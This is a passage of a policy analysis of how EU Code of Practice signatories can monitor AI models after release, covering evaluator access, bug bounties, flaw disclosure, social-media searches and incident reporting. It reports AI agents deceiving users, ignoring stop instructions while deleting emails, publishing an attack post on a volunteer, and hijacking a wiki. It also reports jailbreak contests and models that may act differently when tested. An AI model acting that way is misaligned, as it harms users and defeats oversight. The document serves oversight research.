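Google's AI bounty does not pay for jailbreaks. Google asks people to report them with the feedback button, arguing that it needs to study many such reports together to make lasting improvements. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. Microsoft's Copilot bounty likewise excludes prompt attacks that affect only the person who carries them out. Microsoft's 2025 Zero Day Quest, a contest on cloud and AI security, received more than 600 reports and awarded $1.6 million, but readers can learn very little from these figures about whether Copilot would help someone plan a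 biological attack.

Google's and Microsoft's bug bounty programmes can reveal ways a criminal could take over a user's AI assistant, but they don't pay testers for finding failures that would help the user cause harm. A signatory that told the AI Office it has a bug bounty would therefore have to explain what the bounty pays for.

### What testers find that logs do not

Usage logs record what people have tried, so they can't reveal a way around a safeguard that nobody has found yet, but a tester may discover one. Logs also reveal little about what a model could do without its safeguards. If the model refuses 500 requests for help with a pathogen, the company knows that people asked, but not whether the answers would have been useful. An evaluator can test this with access to a version of the model that refuses almost nothing.

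Testers can also put the same questions to each new version of a model and compare the results. Ordinary conversations vary too much for such a clean comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that external evaluators can help confirm that a developer's own tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities and risks.

A flaw that a tester finds shows that someone with the tester's skill, time and access could get past the safeguard, but it is not evidence of real misuse. To learn whether anyone else has used the same method, the company has to search its logs for it. Finding nothing is only moderately reassuring, because attackers may word their prompts differently or use a service that keeps no logs.

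The company should also mark its testers' accounts. Otherwise, it could mistake a bounty with 300 participants for a sudden rise in interest in chemical weapons among its users.

### The access that evaluators must get

Measure 3.5 guarantees evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including any available chains of thought of both. Which version is most capable is judged separately for each systemic risk.

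"Free" probably means free of charge, since "adequate" already describes the extent of the access. The Measure does not define an adequate number of evaluators. One reasonable test is whether each systemic risk has at least one evaluator with the skills to examine it, because a team made up only of virologists will learn little about the risk of cyberattacks.

A signatory may give broader access to some versions of a model than to others. For example, it could let 20 teams test the ordinary model and only two test the version with the fewest safeguards, under tighter security. It can provide access online, on the evaluators' premises or on its own hardware. It can also publish the model's parameters, although anyone can then use them. A signatory does not have to provide any of this access for a similarly safe or safer model.

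#### Testing before and after release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code has separate rules on external evaluation for full risk assessments, which signatories carry out at least before release and repeat if certain conditions arise later. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses these rules as a benchmark to compare eight developers. A company can do well in that comparison without giving outside evaluators access to its model after release.

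| | Full risk assessment (Appendix 3.5) | Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatory must ensure | Qualified evaluators test the model | Evaluators have access, and decide what to test |
| Choice of evaluators | Expertise, information security and, where needed, a promise of confidentiality | Criteria that the signatory publishes |
| Technical access | May include the model's internal activations | The two model versions and their chains of thought |
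| Time | At least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases | Not specified |
| If no suitable evaluator is available | The signatory takes the added uncertainty into account | No exception |
| The evaluators' test data | No storage or analysis of test runs without permission | Use of results only for systemic risk, no training on test runs without permission |

The restriction on training keeps an evaluator's test valid. If a developer trained its next model on the test questions, the model could learn to pass the test without becoming safer, and the evaluator would have to write new questions.

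Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted "double-blind evaluation" as a technical solution to this problem. The test runs inside a protected computing environment, so Google never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model's parameters. This suits a fixed list of questions but seems less suited to an evaluator who needs to examine the model's internal workings.

### Publication and retaliation

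Evaluators may publish what they find. Under the European Commission's text of the Code, a signatory must have a public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. It cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

This exception could become important, since the most serious findings are often the most dangerous to publish. But an evaluator can usually warn the public that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. A signatory that blocked even such a warning for six months would struggle to justify the delay.

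Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical retaliation, such as suing an evaluator or closing their account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data anyway, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
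3. They do not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the signatory's disclosure procedure.

Most of these are easy to accept, although the third could worry someone who tests biological safeguards. Asking a model for weapons advice to report the answer should not count as endangering the public, but posting the full answer online might. A written test plan that both sides agree on in advance would prevent most arguments about this.

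The larger limitation is that the protection covers only independent external evaluators, and a student who discovers a jailbreak on an ordinary account may not count as one. A company could ban the student for breaking its terms of service without obviously breaching the Code. The promise also binds only the signatory, so it offers no defence against a prosecutor or another company. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the Code's external evaluations but asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" (promises of legal protection for research done in good faith) in later versions.

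A bug bounty participant who signs a confidentiality agreement may never be free to publish their findings, so a signatory to the Code cannot offer a confidential bounty as a substitute for the evaluator access that Measure 3.5 requires.

### Selection criteria and the AI Office's workshops

Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications" from evaluators. The word "applications" suggests that evaluators can ask for access without being invited, even if the company doesn't already know them.

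*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document OpenAI published in September 2026, with four areas for review and seven principles for the work. OpenAI wants assessors to test, among other things, whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether its training rewards deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. These details tell evaluators what OpenAI wants examined, but not what an applicant needs to be accepted.

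A signatory's Framework is an obvious place for such criteria. METR (2025) released a template Framework that anyone may copy, which includes a section on independent external evaluators under post-market monitoring. A signatory that uses the template still has to write and publish criteria that suit its own models.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission, participants responded positively but raised questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The workshop did not produce a binding standard, and in a report published on 21 October the AI Office described its views as current ones that may change.

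The scores could help with borderline cases. The Code says that an independent evaluator has no financial dependence on the signatory, which still allows it to accept some of the signatory's money. An organisation is probably independent of OpenAI if it earns 2% of its income from the company and probably not if it earns 80%, and a published scale would make the cases in between more predictable. The scale would not apply to experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate models, because its *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded them.

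### Evaluators inside the company

Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has moved to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for weeks or months. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot inspect. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The first two reasons apply equally to the access that Measure 3.5 guarantees after release. Chains of thought may help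 with the third, but only if they mention that the model is being tested.

The terms of the new pilots vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment, and its staff can read unedited chains of thought. OpenAI approves the people involved, decides whether to grant more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

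Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

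The criticism is fair when judged against Altman's promise, but it does not show a breach of Measure 3.5, which gives evaluators no right to interview staff or read their messages. A redaction could be more of a problem under the Code, because permanently removing a finding about a released model from a report by evaluators who had access under Measure 3.5 would be hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit. Removing a trade secret that readers don't need would be easier to defend.

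The AI Office may clarify some of this. A second invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. The workshop's questions include what evaluators should be able to publish, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show where something is missing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". Mistral, which has signed the Code, came last on safety overall. The index suggests that practice varies widely among signatories, but it covers much more than evaluator access, so Mistral's rank does not show that it has failed to provide such access.

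### Scientific studies, community tests and leaderboards

Measure 3.5 also suggests, but does not require, supporting scientific study of the model and establishing community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards. Outside teams' studies of Claude conversations are an example of scientific support. Anthropic also reports that it tests its usage policies in depth with external experts, who can spot problems in their fields that the company's staff might overlook.

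A community evaluation can produce far more attacks than a small team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded (about 3%). That percentage does not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make them fail. More important for monitoring, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

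Leaderboards make results easy to compare, but many of them don't measure systemic risk. The best-known chatbot leaderboard, LMArena, ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, and an attacker might prefer the more dangerous one. Companies can also game a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A leaderboard for systemic risk would need secret questions that change regularly, and it should not publish which model is most helpful for building a weapon.

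### The case for a shared system of flaw disclosure

Someone who finds a jailbreak often has to work out alone whom to tell. One company may pay for it, another may want it sent through a feedback button, and a third may ban the account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI lags far behind software security in this respect, and propose three changes:

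- Testers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
- Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them in good faith.
- A shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone whom the flaw may affect.

The best argument for reporting a flaw to more than one developer is that different companies' models often share it. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks on agents also transfer between models. If the tester tells only one developer, the others' models remain vulnerable.

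The Code's publication rule makes coordination even more useful. Suppose an evaluator with access to models from two signatories finds a flaw that affects both, and she tells the second company four weeks after the first. If she publishes when the first company's six weeks are over, the second will have had only two weeks to respond. Giving the second company its full six weeks would mean the public learns of the flaw ten weeks after her first report. A shared system would avoid this problem by informing both companies on the same day.

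Security is the most serious objection. A database of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and governments, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Software companies can often distribute a patch before they publish a flaw, but developers cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A shared system could reduce this danger by telling all developers what kind of safeguard fails and giving the exact method only to those whose models it affects, though somebody would have to test which models those are.

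Cost is a smaller objection for large developers than for small ones. If a company received 1,000 reports a week and each took half an hour to check, checking them would take about a dozen full-time staff. Many of the reports would concern rude or mistaken answers. A common reporting form would save some of this work, and a narrower scope would save more. It makes sense to start with universal jailbreaks and agent failures that relate to the four specified systemic risks, and to leave other complaints to each company's own channels.

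Legal protection is harder to organise. A developer can promise not to sue people who test its own model, but it cannot make that promise for its competitors. A tester checking whether a flaw transfers to five companies' models would need permission from all five. Signatories could solve part of this without changing the law by publishing the same safe-harbour terms and extending them to people who are not approved evaluators. They would probably want to exclude anyone who publishes a dangerous method without warning them first.

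## Public forums, social media, code repositories and incident databases

Many people who discover a jailbreak or lose files to an AI agent post a screenshot, share their code or talk to a journalist without ever telling the developer. The developer can find this material through open-source intelligence, the systematic collection and analysis of publicly available information. This is a good way to discover problems, though it doesn't reliably measure how often they happen.

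Measure 3.5 lists monitoring repositories, malware, forums and social media only as an example, but signatories must review some outside sources for serious incidents. Measure 3.1 in the European Commission's text also suggests using open-source intelligence and incident databases to study a risk in general, whichever model causes it. A company can use the same search for all three purposes.

### How a search works

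*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes one such search in detail. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They looked for AI systems that had deceived people or acted against their wishes in real use, and their search covered five months from October 2025.

They chose to search X because many software developers use it and some earlier failures of AI agents first became public there. As a result, their data probably contain too many coding agents and too few chatbots in schools or hospitals.

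The search matched posts that mentioned AI and included either a word suggesting deception or disobedience, or an expression of shock or fear. Posts also needed an image or a link to a shared conversation, which excluded claims without evidence. The shock and fear terms matched many irrelevant posts, but they also found posts that described a problem in unexpected terms.

A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, scored the strength of evidence in the rest from 0 to 9, and posts scoring 5 or higher counted as credible. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and checked 14 viral stories by hand.

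| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About one post in 3,800 was credible. A company that read a random sample of 1,000 posts to save money would have a 77% chance of finding no credible ones, so it makes more sense to use software to screen every post.

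Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, so it did about as well as another expert on this small sample. The test did not measure how many real incidents the first filter had removed.

#### Authenticity and attribution

A link to a shared conversation is strong evidence because the developer hosts the conversation on its own website. Screenshots are much easier to fake. The researchers told Claude to give low scores to jokes, advertisements and cases that an ordinary error could explain equally well, but the 698 incidents may still include some fakes. Of these incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility.

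Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

It can also be hard to tell which model was responsible. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that works with models from many developers, so the product's name does not identify the model.

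Once an analyst has a credible case, they need to pass it to the people who assess systemic risk. A useful record would include the date, the product, the model version if known, and the analyst's confidence in each, plus a copy of the post in case it disappears.

### Code, malware and forums

Software repositories show what people are building around a model. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes attackers experimenting with a GitHub project that gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a collection of more than 85,000 past software vulnerabilities. Defenders could use the project too, so its existence does not prove misuse, but it is a reason for Anthropic to look more closely.

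Malware can provide much firmer evidence, because some malicious programs now send requests to a language model while they run. For example, the Android malware PROMPTSPY sent a description of the victim's screen to a Gemini model, which returned the positions to tap. The security company ESET discovered the program, and Google then found further functions in it and disabled the attackers' resources. The program contained the model's name and a fixed prompt, which left little doubt about which developer needed to act.

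Attribution is less useful when attackers use an open model. Russian military hackers used a program called PromptSteal against Ukrainian targets in 2025. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the program relied on an open model hosted on Hugging Face, and the Ukrainian government was the first to find the malware. The model's developer could have identified its model from the malware but would probably have had no logs of the attack.

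Sometimes the only clue that an AI model was involved is the style of the code. Google found a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown flaw and was highly confident that an AI model had helped, because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but several other developers' models write code in this style, so the style alone does not identify the model.

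Forums are useful for learning about jailbreaks and illicit services. Hobbyists often share jailbreaks to get a chatbot to write explicit fiction, but the same method may work for questions about weapons. Criminals advertise "uncensored" chatbots, many of which are ordinary models with new instructions. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that two such products, both called WormGPT, ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. xAI could look for the seller among its customers, but Mistral had less chance of finding one because people can download Mixtral and run it themselves.

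Sellers on criminal forums exaggerate, so an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works. Many of these forums are closed to the public, and entering them under a false identity goes beyond open-source intelligence. Most signatories would do better to buy reports from a security firm that already monitors them.

### News, police reports and research

News and police reports are most useful for identifying severe harm to people. If a family sues a developer after a death, the court documents may include long extracts from the person's conversations with the model. But lawsuits often come months after the harm, and their claims are one side's account.

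Research papers can reveal a dangerous tendency in a model before it harms anyone, and they usually describe their methods well enough for a developer to repeat the test. Because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a paper appears, a signatory that reads such a paper should repeat the test on its current model.

### AI incident databases

Public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares entries from the three main ones.

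| Database | Entries in the comparison | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | Contributors submit reports, which editors group into numbered incidents |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | An independent repository that links each incident to its sources |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | Software collects and labels news from around the world |

Many entries in incident databases have little to do with systemic risk. In September 2026, the newest case on the AI Incident Database's home page concerned a police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was dating. It may also be unclear which model was involved. The database's *social media users* page lists a case in which a Malaysian couple drove three hours to visit a cable car that existed only in a video "purportedly" made with Google's Veo 3.

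The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of incidents. The OECD AI Incidents Monitor has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the British study of nearly 700 cases. Entries can also outnumber incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the same three databases, and warns that the databases may record related events separately.

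*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains why many incidents never reach a database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each of these four stages passed it, about 6% of all incidents would be recorded.

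Recorded incidents are a biased sample of those that occur. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is much more likely to be recorded than a slow change in someone's mental health. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that none of its cases includes a child's own account.

Well-known companies also receive more attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company listed with the US financial regulator except Alphabet. This may reflect OpenAI's fame and number of users as much as its safety. The study's main count links an incident to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but not to the supplier of the model inside it, which is the company the Code covers.

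The databases seem particularly weak on loss of control. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had found on X. An agent that ignores its instructions and deletes some code is worrying, but few newspapers would cover it. A signatory can use the databases to study past failures and check that it has not overlooked a widely reported case, but it should not expect early warnings from them.

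### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals first built these programs to test their own defences. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advises organisations on defending themselves.

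The frameworks need a language model. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers used cheap open models or got access through illegal resellers. A developer's own logs don't reveal either practice.

The victims see a different part of the same attack. In *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, Faisal (2026) reports that victims experienced rapid, automated attempts on their internet-facing services. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network. Defenders could sometimes identify the framework, most often Artex, but could not tell from the framework which model it was using.

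The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools they could have used without AI. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A developer that tested only whether its model could discover new kinds of attack might therefore miss these changes. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports similar findings from Google, including a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

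The warning also shows that public evidence can arrive late. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of known flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may refer to slightly different things, but a signatory that relied on official warnings would have learned of the problem at least two months after it began.

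The NCSC also noted that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, which could change if the frameworks become stealthier. Companies that release downloadable models have the most reason to monitor such warnings.

### Rising counts without a denominator

In the British study, incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI probably does not explain the whole increase. But several popular coding agents came out during the same months. If people used agents five times as much, incidents could have risen this much without the agents becoming less obedient.

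The same think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. OECD AI Incidents Monitor's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the rise as nearly a doubling. But June was unusually quiet, since the monthly average for the year was above 200. The July figure was also slightly lower than the 319 incidents in the last month of the original study, although the method may have changed since then.

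The observatory expects its figures to be too low. Most of its 2026 cases came from software developers posting on X (Eastern Eye, 2026). Many people with similar experiences never post about them, and employers' confidentiality rules may prevent others from posting.

Changes in publicity can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports to the AI Incident Database, but journalists may stop covering failures as they become routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the database could show a stable number of incidents while the real number rises.

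Another gap is that the three main databases rely mostly on English-language sources, while a signatory has to assess risks across an EU with 24 official languages. A search in English could miss a jailbreak that spreads on a Polish forum. Language models make it fairly cheap to search in other languages, so a large developer has little excuse not to.

### Access to platforms and the privacy of people who post

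Social networks decide how much of their data outsiders can collect, and at what price. X belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to buy its data from a competitor. The Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to public data on very large platforms, but they must be independent of commercial interests, which would normally exclude an AI developer. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give these researchers access.

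A signatory could fund a university or non-profit to do the monitoring, as long as the researchers stayed independent. It could also use several platforms, so that a change in one company's prices would not end its monitoring.

The GDPR also applies to public posts. It has an exception for sensitive information that people have clearly made public themselves, but this does not cover what a screenshot reveals about someone else. People may make a conversation public by accident. In 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that had made them searchable.

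Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed names and user IDs before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only language models that do not keep inputs for training. But their paper links to the original posts it describes, which lets readers check the evidence and also identify who wrote the posts. A company doesn't need to publish such links, and it can delete the poster's name once it has verified the incident.

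### Using public posts to search the logs

A single post is weak evidence, but a developer can learn from it what to look for, then check its own logs to find out whether the event happened and how common it is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems.

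For example, a user might post a screenshot of a coding agent that deleted files after being told not to. The developer could search for other sessions in which a deletion followed such an instruction. If it found 10 cases in two million sessions with the old model and 40 in two million with the new one, the rate would have risen from 5 to 20 per million. This measurement would not depend on whether the original screenshot was real.

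The workload is manageable. The British search found fewer than five incidents a day across all developers, so one or two analysts at a large company could follow up every case that might involve its models. A false lead would take them a few hours.

Finding incidents quickly matters because a company may delete ordinary conversations after 30 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incident databases can take weeks or months to add a report. Social media posts can appear within minutes, so they are worth monitoring alongside the databases.

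If the logs could not have captured the activity, the developer can still try to reproduce the reported behaviour on its own copy of the model. This would show whether the behaviour is possible, but not how many people have encountered it.

A provider can also start from its logs and search online for matching material. Google saw people involved in influence operations use Gemini to help write articles and create other material, but did not find that material when it searched online. The users may never have published it, or may have changed it too much for Google to recognise.

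## Reports from companies that build on or deploy the model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows what the product is for and hears its customers' complaints, while the model's developer may see only the text passing through its servers. Reports from these companies could give the developer this information, but the Code does not bind them, and under the AI Act's incident rules their reports go to authorities, not to the developer. Those rules will also affect few companies before December 2027. Until then, what a signatory learns from its business customers depends mostly on its contracts and on how much the customers trust it.

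### What the developer cannot see

If a bank sends a model a customer's income, debts and payment history and asks for a summary, the developer can't tell from the request whether a loan officer used the summary to refuse a mortgage or a programmer was testing new software. A request to "reply warmly to this message" could come from a hotel's booking service or from a companion app for lonely teenagers. The developer may be able to learn the app's purpose from its standing instructions, but not what happened to the teenagers who used it.

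Data protection law often prevents the developer from reading business customers' data for its own purposes, so the developer may be unable to use even the clues it has.

A developer knows where a business customer is billed but may not know where that customer's users live. This makes it hard to answer questions like the one Uuk reports the Commission asking, about where recent incidents had affected the EU.

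### How a report travels, and where it stops

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells an ambulance service a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The tool sends a transcript of each call to a signatory's model. The model rates a stroke as non-urgent, the ambulance arrives an hour late and the caller dies. The table shows who would have to report the death if the Act's rules for high-risk systems already applied to the tool.

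| Party | What it knows | Whom it must tell | Why the report may stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher (end user) | The rating, and perhaps the death | Nobody, under the Act | Blames the caller's unclear description |
| Ambulance service (deployer) | The death, the recording and the tool's log | The software firm, then the national authority | Treats the delay as a staffing problem |
| Software firm (downstream provider) | The tool's instructions and the model it used | The national authority, within ten days | Rewrites the instructions and closes the case |
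| Signatory (model provider) | At most a transcript and a rating | The AI Office, within ten days of learning that its model was involved | Never hears of the death |
| AI Office | What the signatory or the national authority reports | Not applicable | Does not connect the death with the model |

The software firm is the most important link for the signatory because it knows both that someone died and whose model was involved. But the firm can solve its own problem by instructing the model to treat slurred speech as urgent, which would leave the fault in place for other firms that use the model for similar work. If 20 firms each saw two such errors a year, each might attribute them to chance. A signatory that heard about all 40 could notice that they involved slurred speech.

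The AI Office could hear of the death before the signatory does. Article 73 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, but it does not require anyone to tell the model's provider. The signatory might first learn of the death from a request for information.

Some victims have no contract with the model's developer or with any company that builds on or deploys the model. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems five days before OpenAI revealed that OpenAI's models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A victim may be able to describe an attack in detail without knowing which developer to contact, so a signatory's reporting channel should also accept reports from companies that can't name the model.

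### What the Code asks of signatories

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell downstream providers and downstream modifiers about reporting channels. Downstream modifiers are companies that alter the model itself, for instance by training it further. A clear notice in the model's technical documentation would probably be enough. Neither this duty nor the Code's recital on cooperation obliges downstream companies to report anything, because only signatories have made the commitments.

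Other parts of the European Commission's text are difficult to comply with without such reports. A signatory may need to update its Model Report if the way other companies integrate the model into their systems changes materially. After a serious incident, it has to analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model, though it can record what it does not yet know. In the ambulance case, a signatory with no help from the software firm might have to leave most of this analysis blank.

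### Article 73 and its new dates

The Act itself places reporting duties on some downstream companies. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. The deadlines for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and other serious harm match those in the Code. If the signatory had built the ambulance tool itself, the report would go to the AI Office instead, under a change that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises.

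The Commission explained these duties in draft guidance in September 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer would have 24 hours to inform the system's provider and would take over the provider's duties if the provider did not answer within that time. An AI output can count as a cause even if it led to harm only through a human decision, so the ambulance service could not avoid reporting just because a dispatcher had accepted the rating. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

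It is easy to get the starting date wrong. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not change that. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the deployer's duty to inform the provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules apply from the following dates:

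- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency dispatch;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 73 probably has almost nothing to apply to until then. The amended Article 111 supports this reading because it exempts systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the ambulance service is a public authority and the tool's design stays the same, the rules might not cover the tool for almost four years. Replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change and bring the date forward, but the article does not settle this.

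Even after 2028, Article 73 reports will provide limited information about systemic risk. The listed areas include education, employment, migration and policing, but not general coding assistants or most laboratory software, where signs of cyber offence or biological misuse are more likely to appear. The draft guidance also sets high thresholds for reporting. Only serious violations affecting many people count, so a recruitment tool that rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity would not trigger a report.

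Banks and hospitals often have reporting duties under other EU laws. Where those duties are equivalent to those in Article 73, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights rules. A bank would therefore report a system failure to its financial supervisor, which may have no reason to consider the company that trained the model.

Article 73 does not cover near misses. If the dispatcher had noticed the stroke and overruled the tool, nobody would have had to report anything, even though the model would have made the same mistake. Even developers find near misses hard to classify. OpenAI filed an EU incident report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a case without demonstrated harm has no obvious deadline.

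### What contracts can add

A signatory can use its contracts to require reports that the law does not. Standard terms have tended to focus on account security and prohibited uses. OpenAI's 2025 business terms, for example, required customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts promptly. Such a clause does not require them to report a dangerous answer from the model. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review the model's output in some sensitive uses, which may prevent harm but does not help Anthropic learn when harm occurs.

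A useful notice clause would cover suspected harm and near misses, so that customers would not have to wait for proof before reporting. It could borrow the 24-hour deadline from the Commission's draft guidance. The customer would state the time, the model version, the request's identification number and what its product did with the model's answer. The developer could use the identification number to find the exchange in its logs, if it still has them. The software firm would also have to put a similar clause in its own contracts, because the ambulance service has no contract with the signatory.

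Evidence can also be lost if a report comes late. Article 73 forbids the system's provider from altering the system, before informing the authorities, in ways that could distort a later investigation. The signatory is not that provider, and if nobody tells it about the death, it might replace the model the next day in a routine update or delete its record of the exchange after 30 days.

The deployer's records may last longer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, and describes logging as a "two-way interface" that also gives feedback to model developers. That description is optimistic, because the duty to keep logs doesn't require deployers to send them to anyone. A contract could require the deployer to preserve the relevant log after an incident and share the parts that the law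 allows.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a model's supplier and the provider of a high-risk system built on it will need a written agreement on the information and assistance that the system's provider requires. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine. The agreement serves the system's provider, but the two companies could easily add a clause on reporting incidents to the model's supplier.

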